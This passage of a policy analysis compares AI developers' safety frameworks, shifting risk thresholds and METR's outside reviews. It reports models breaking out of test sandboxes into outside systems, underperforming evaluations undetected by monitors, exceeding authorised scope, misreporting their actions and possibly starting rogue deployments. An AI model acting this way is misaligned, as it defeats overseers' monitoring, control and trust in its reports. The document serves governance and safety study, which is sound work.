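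It is less clear who at DeepMind is personally responsible for the judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that only Anthropic documented a post resembling a dedicated executive risk officer.

### Numbers for tests but not for catastrophe

None of these three frameworks gives a probability of catastrophe or sets a maximum acceptable probability. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that its risk reports "quantify risk", but its policy does not require a number or define "very low", the level Anthropic gave in February 2026 for catastrophic risk from automated research.

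The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses "very low", for a violation that adds no more than 10⁻⁶ a year to the frequency of core damage. A critic who calculates an increase of 10⁻⁵ a year can show that the label is wrong. Anthropic's label has no numerical range, so two people could agree that a risk is "very low" without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

OpenAI did publish measurements comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

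| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | Never |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

These are large improvements, but it takes several more numbers to get from a refusal rate to a risk estimate. A minimal model of the danger from hackers would be

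severe attacks per year = serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that cause severe harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 serious attempts a year and that 8.5 per cent get through. If 1 in 10,000 of those causes severe harm, the result is 0.0085 severely harmful attacks a year, or one in about 118 years. If 1 in 100 does, the result is 0.85, or nearly one a year. OpenAI's refusal test helps estimate only the share of attempts that get through, but the hundredfold difference between these results comes from the share of those that cause severe harm.

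Even the middle factor is uncertain, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has filters and monitoring to catch what the model fails to refuse, so the true figure could be much lower.

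The perfect result in the second row also has limits. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, a result of zero would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3 per cent. It would also be weak evidence if Astra behaved differently when it recognised a test. OpenAI reported that Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors detecting it. It also found Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than Sol's. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. Both points are fair, but the company's case for release depended partly on the same kind of monitoring.

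### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

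Their ideal framework begins with a risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. The company then chooses measurable warning signs and, for each one, a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet. It uses a risk model to explain why meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. If the company cannot meet the standard, it pauses.

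No framework came close to this. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent overall.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
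| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have much less to copy in risk analysis, the part that would produce a risk estimate. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and their plans for preventing loss of control over AI systems mainly described open research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

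The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than they do in practice. They record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involved judgement. A high score would not guarantee safety. Boeing worked with numerical limits, documented procedures and a regulator, and still misjudged the MCAS software. But investigators could use its numbers and documented assumptions to show where the analysis had gone wrong, which would be much harder with most of these frameworks.

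### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic has published a log of changes to its policy since 2023, so outsiders can track its requirements over time. The table lists changes that relaxed or narrowed those requirements.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now triggers more testing, not stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability does not call for stronger safeguards |
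| October 2024 | An argument that the model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | The longest interval between full assessments rises from three months to six | Three months forced teams to test often instead of well |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risks in question |
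| July 2026 | The research threshold excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate | Such progress might continue at the same pace without running away |

Each reason is sensible on its own, but drift would look the same from outside. Two of the October 2024 changes also followed failures to meet the old rules. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin between a model and a threshold. It then lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin, saying the science was not mature enough to support a precise margin. It judged that neither failure had posed more than minimal risk.

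Not all of the changes made the policy easier to satisfy. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in March 2025. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review. A company that only wanted fewer obligations would not have made these changes or kept such a clear log.

The changes to the research threshold show how hard it is to tell learning from drift. In 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, and a model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its evidence included the survey of 16 employees. Two weeks later Anthropic published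 a complete rewrite of the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

Anthropic had partly compensated for the uncertainty by promising to report on the sabotage risk of every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a safeguard because the reports no longer depended on whether the company judged that a model had crossed the threshold. Still, Anthropic removed the lower threshold just as its models were getting close enough for it to matter. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

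The July 2026 change is harder to judge. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI models doing research doubled it again, so the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But the models would already be able to double the pace of research, so progress could speed up sharply without any new model if the shortage ended.

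A company that changes a threshold could apply both the old and new versions to its next few models and publish both results. Banks under the output floor already calculate their capital twice in a similar way. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, readers would know that the change had affected the result and could judge the reason for it.

In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of danger tracked under its Preparedness Framework, arguing that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing. The earlier version of the framework included a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their beliefs. OpenAI may be right that persuasion belongs under other policies, but the framework no longer requires it to estimate that risk.

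### Disputes about whether a rule applies

A developer can leave a threshold unchanged but decide that it does not cover a particular model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three such cases from the records of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification meant the framework required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Under that reading, the requirement depended on an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for.

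The same month, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later said that it had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on that model. Google may have tested the update properly, but users could not have known that when they got access.

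xAI, the developer of Grok, had a numerical limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing the limit, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. One score just under a limit proves nothing, unlike the cluster of pollution readings in Gujarat. But the coding model shows that a precise number does not bind a company that also decides which models it covers.

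Gallagher is a critic of the companies and chose cases that made them look bad, so the list cannot show how often developers follow their rules. But it shows that disagreements reach the public only after release, when nobody has the authority to settle them.

### Rivals and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral form of this promise. It now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

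Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

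Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that crosses the research threshold, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all its rivals with such models can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, when commercial pressure would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

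In that kind of race, Anthropic could argue that its own models add little to a risk that already exists. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This is a useful check, but every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each create an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year. The combined chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. If one stops, the total falls only to 3.9 per cent, so each company can truthfully say that most of the risk would remain without it. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by setting a total limit on risk and dividing it among the failure conditions. Nobody has set a total limit for AI or divided one among developers.

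Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for abandoning its binding commitments. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting that they had them could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

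The bias in German banks' risk estimates supports Karnofsky's concern. A developer may be more candid about danger if doing so does not automatically stop its work. But an estimate protects nobody if it has no consequences. Other industries have tried to keep the consequences and have someone else make the judgement, or at least check it. Anthropic instead weakened the consequences and left the judgement to its own executives.

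In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. A company that has withdrawn one commitment when it became burdensome will also find it harder to persuade outsiders that it will keep the next one.

### When OpenAI held back its own models

OpenAI accepted delays and a heavier computing load in August 2026. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra seemed close to the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August under stricter security. New monitoring used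 about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The break-in also shows how underestimating a model can weaken oversight of it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Boeing's mild hazard grade for MCAS had similarly reduced scrutiny of that system.

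In September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

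This is the best evidence that a developer's own assessment can stop a release. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to withhold the model, and a company that always found a way to approve its products would have released it. However, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. That made cancelling this upgrade easier than it would have been to cancel the only product that could keep up with a rival.

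The kind of test probably helped, because comparing a model with its predecessor on the same evaluation leaves less to argue about than OpenAI's capability thresholds, which require a judgement about what a model could do in the world and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A company that has just advertised its last model as its best aligned will also find it awkward to release a worse one. Developers could adopt a fixed rule that a new model may not do worse than the previous one on certain evaluations, and publish the list of evaluations in advance.

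Such a rule would not limit total risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but customers give it three times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by half. The harm from each incident may also grow as models become more capable.

Outsiders cannot judge how reliable OpenAI's assessments are from a single cancellation. They would need to know how many models the company has assessed, which ones failed a test, and how often it released a model that had failed.

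## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. It has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but in May 2026 it found that the company's argument did not support that conclusion. In 2026 METR also began making its own assessments, first of four developers together and later inside Anthropic.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's arguments

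The earliest review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and a similar one about Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The May 2026 review instead covered the risk that AI would automate research and development (R&D).

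| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The same for Opus 4.6 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field is very low |
| Private material METR saw | Full report, draft internal review, test data, answers to a checklist | Five passages missing from the public report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal review, monitoring results, survey questions and details of the follow-up |
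| Redactions | Small cuts to Anthropic's report; none to METR's review | Five passages of Anthropic's report | None to METR's review; Anthropic asked for no comment on specific cuts to its own report |
| METR's verdict | Agreed | Agreed, but thought several supporting claims weak | Agreed, but thought the report's evidence inadequate |
| Main objection | The model might hide bad goals without spelling them out in its reasoning | The model might behave better when it recognises a test | The survey was weak evidence, and AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it |
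| Anthropic's changes | Revised the report; METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 | Sent METR a revised version on 3 March | METR expected it to correct its account of the survey |
| Timing | Five months after Opus 4's release | Weeks after release | Months after release |

In October 2025, METR listed the assumptions its own judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. METR's most useful question came from this list. Several of the assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out instead of giving them up.

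Anthropic first said that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was too favourable, but nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead.

METR had few ways to check Anthropic's other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen what the company had written, and Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and that person's account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. The review therefore relied on Anthropic's honesty, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied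 on FirstEnergy's at Davis-Besse.

METR was better able to check the redactions, because it saw the report with and without them. Anthropic (2025) said it had cut text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive details. METR agreed that every cut fitted one of these reasons, and confirmed that the public version marked each cut where it occurred. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some withheld evidence about the differences between models, and the company added a description. Readers of the public version cannot judge whether a redaction is justified, so this check requires an outside reviewer with the full text.

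In March 2026 METR's main doubt was about Anthropic's tests for misalignment. Opus 4.6 might have detected that it was being tested, and METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed, so they could have missed more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organisations' systems that January, during a cybersecurity test that should have had no internet connection. METR's statement remains true, because it was about public use. But nobody had yet found this incident in March, which shows that a lack of known incidents is weak reassurance unless someone has searched for them thoroughly.

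### The gap in the automated research argument

The argument that METR reviewed in May comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. It had four steps:

1. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, and reported that none thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.
2. The model is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
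3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it serves as an early proxy for other fields.
4. A model that cannot fully automate research poses little risk of this kind.

METR found a weakness in every step. In step 1, Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and it also miscounted the answers. One of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 of 16 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not say.

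The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic named the survey after the safety level at stake and told staff that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor. It was more worried that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, as it had found in its earlier trials with software developers.

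The survey's lowest answer covered every probability below 50 per cent, so even unanimous agreement that the threshold was not met could not show that the risk was "very low", however many people were surveyed. METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1 per cent, or letting people write any percentage.

METR thought step 3 was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, for example by comparing AI with human experts in several sciences. METR did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

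Step 4 contained the largest gap, because AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine for this work and one for decisions. If AI does the nine weeks' work in a tenth of the time, the project takes

0.9 + 1 = 1.9 weeks,

which is more than five times as fast. The model would not have fully automated research, so Anthropic's argument would have rated the risk as low, although the pace of progress had changed enormously.

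METR graded each of Anthropic's claims separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it marked itself "uncertain" on whether the model's inability to automate research was enough to make the risk low.

METR based its conclusion substantially on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report.

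This outside evidence is fairly good, because many customers would like to automate research and a company that succeeded would have reason to advertise it. Public use is weaker evidence about sabotage, which a model would presumably try to conceal. But Anthropic did not have months of public use to draw on when it released Opus 4.6. METR could use this evidence to show that the risk had turned out to be low, but not that Anthropic had good grounds for thinking so at the time. A company that was right for inadequate reasons may use the same reasoning for its next model, which will be more capable.

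METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools the survey had asked about. These corrections dealt with one significant issue and one minor one, but left the objections to the survey's scale and to step 4 unresolved. METR advised readers to use the original review. That was sensible, because a review of only the corrected text would have hidden the errors Anthropic had made before outside review. In October 2025 METR had published only its view of the final draft, so readers learned how many issues had been on the earlier list but not what they all were.

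The May review was also slow relative to the pace of AI development. METR started on 6 March and sent its final versions 52 days later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

Outside reviewers can check a model earlier, but they usually get less access. On 9 June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an ordinary remote connection and received a little extra information from Anthropic. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but called the evaluation preliminary.

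### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The increase counts in Anthropic's favour, because an estimate that could never rise would be worthless.

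The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that it had not and said that in the Trust's place he would at least request one next time. METR reviewed two sections, but under arrangements with Anthropic. Its review of the misalignment section, by Jurkovic and colleagues, appeared 67 days after the report, and its review of the automated R&D section appeared 16 days after that.

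Neither review covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web thought contained the most serious disclosure. For about eleven months, Anthropic had not run its biological-weapons filters on conversations with contractors. METR had not reviewed the equivalent sections in February's report either. Its expertise is in AI research and misalignment, so readers can take too much reassurance from hearing that METR reviewed the report.

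For the automated R&D section, METR had access to a private version of the report that differed in emphasis from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling, the mark it uses in its threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

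METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was defensible because it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers would have reacted differently if they had known that the company thought the factor might be above 2. A reviewer with only the public report could not have discovered this.

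### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's reviews start from the developer's claim, but METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. An agent here is a model that carries out tasks, such as writing and running code, with some independence.

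Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered detailed questions about what the models could do, how they were used and how staff monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote one report on all four companies. Because METR assessed the companies rather than a single product, it did not have to wait for a release and could include models unavailable to the public.

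METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months.

That same March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low. The two findings are compatible, because a small rogue deployment that staff could shut down is not a catastrophe, but they would leave a reader with very different impressions. Anthropic asked how likely the worst outcome was and reached a reassuring answer, while METR's assessment of how far the agents could already get gave early warning of a growing problem.

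The companies had no right to approve the joint report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. Each could still redact or anonymise its own confidential information. METR mentioned these cuts only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

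METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing these compromises. But leaving out comparisons meant the public learned little about whether one of the four AI developers was unusually optimistic. This was a rare chance to find out, because all four gave METR similar information at the same time. In banking, comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrowers exposed the bias.

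### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment was much deeper but covered only one company, Anthropic, and one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

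They compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
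| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Its central estimate, a doubling mostly due to AI, is therefore almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Someone could defend choosing an analysis that gives 1.1 or 1.4 to stay below the threshold, or could choose one that gives 2.9 to raise the alarm. METR published the whole range, which is the best protection against such selection.

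Readers cannot check how METR reached its judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove information that, it said, "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since details of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same. METR responded by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

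*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature for this reason. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but AI developers do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. Anthropic would reply that some of it is too dangerous or valuable to publish. As a partial solution, a second group of evaluators could see the same redacted material and write its own conclusion before reading METR's. If the two groups disagreed widely, readers would know that the judgement depended on who made it.

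### Investigations after incidents

Developers have also let METR investigate after an incident. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models in the break-in at Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits when early drafts left questions open. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant data from OpenAI's systems. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

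Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent inquiry into four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says that METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. In early December 2026, METR's home page featured its investigation at OpenAI but no findings from the Anthropic inquiry.

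Preparing for the inquiry has already improved Anthropic's account. The company had searched about 141,000 records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. While gathering records for METR in August, it found a set that its first search had missed, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. The July explanation was more comfortable for the company because it meant that a faulty test setup was mostly to blame. Anthropic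 published the correction itself, before METR had reported.

### GovAI's proposal for embedded assessments

Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, and several other institutions want to make this kind of access routine. Their paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. It traces the idea to METR's first trial at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks examining part of the company's monitoring. It also lists seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle.

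| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
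| When do they come? | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | If they cannot stay continuously, on a schedule and after set events |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time government |

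The evaluators would keep control of the text. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether any cut affected their conclusions. The developer would then have to publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because AI companies change their internal systems so often that a finding can soon be out of date. Occasional reviews also let a developer invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. If every company does this, the published reviews will look excellent whatever the state of the industry. A fixed schedule removes this choice but gives staff time to tidy up. Unannounced visits avoid both problems, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need security vetting and special equipment.

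Nuclear and bank regulators have long used resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each plant, and American bank supervisors keep staff permanently at the largest banks. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, however, inspectors saw warning signs for years and their regional office hardly mentioned them. Rules for escalating concerns may therefore matter as much as access to offices and computer systems.

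Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's outlook. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who are not embedded should periodically review the findings of those who are. This could combine close knowledge of the company with detachment from it, which European bank supervision struggled to do. They also discuss a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor, mainly to protect trade secrets. A similar wait before evaluators may join the company they assess would protect their independence, since someone hoping for a job there has a reason to be agreeable.

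To reassure developers, Charnock and colleagues suggest an exit clause that could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the worst findings, which would undermine their other suggestions. At a minimum, the evaluators should be free to announce that the company has withdrawn. They also acknowledge that companies that join any voluntary scheme take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid by refusing. Courts can demand an outsider's findings, as one did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

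The proposal would also need many more evaluators. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to study one question at Anthropic. If each of the three recommended areas needed a team of that size all year, one developer would need seven or eight evaluators and five developers would need about 38. The evaluators would need skills that AI companies pay very well for.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, after promising stronger outside assessment and signing a White House accord on the subject. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, says that the METR team has six people, with company computers and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication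 of their risk analysis.

### METR's independence

The companies' control over METR's findings has weakened over time, while METR's access has grown.

| Arrangement | Who started it | What METR could see | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of October 2025 | Anthropic | Full report, selected private evidence, one interview | Review it for confidential information |
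| Review of May 2026 | Anthropic | Public report and selected private evidence | Redact it or veto it entirely |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | METR, with four willing companies | Internal models and private information | Redact its own information, or withdraw silently beforehand |
| November 2026 assessment | METR and Anthropic | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact confidential information, but not conceal that it had done so |
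| GovAI's proposal | Developer and evaluator, under agreed terms | What comparable employees see | Redact narrowly defined sensitive information |

METR has never had the power to stop a release. GovAI's evaluators could not stop one either, though they could take a serious concern to a company's board. The strongest sanction is bad publicity, and a veto over publication or a silent exit weakens even that. Anthropic did not use its veto in May, although the review was critical, which is some evidence of good faith. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders could be sure that no other review had gone unpublished.

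Money is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat, because METR accepts only model access and usage credits from developers. But METR says it uses the access and credits from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon for its research and engineering as well as for individual assessments. An organisation that studies frontier models would find that access difficult to replace, since some of the models are not for sale.

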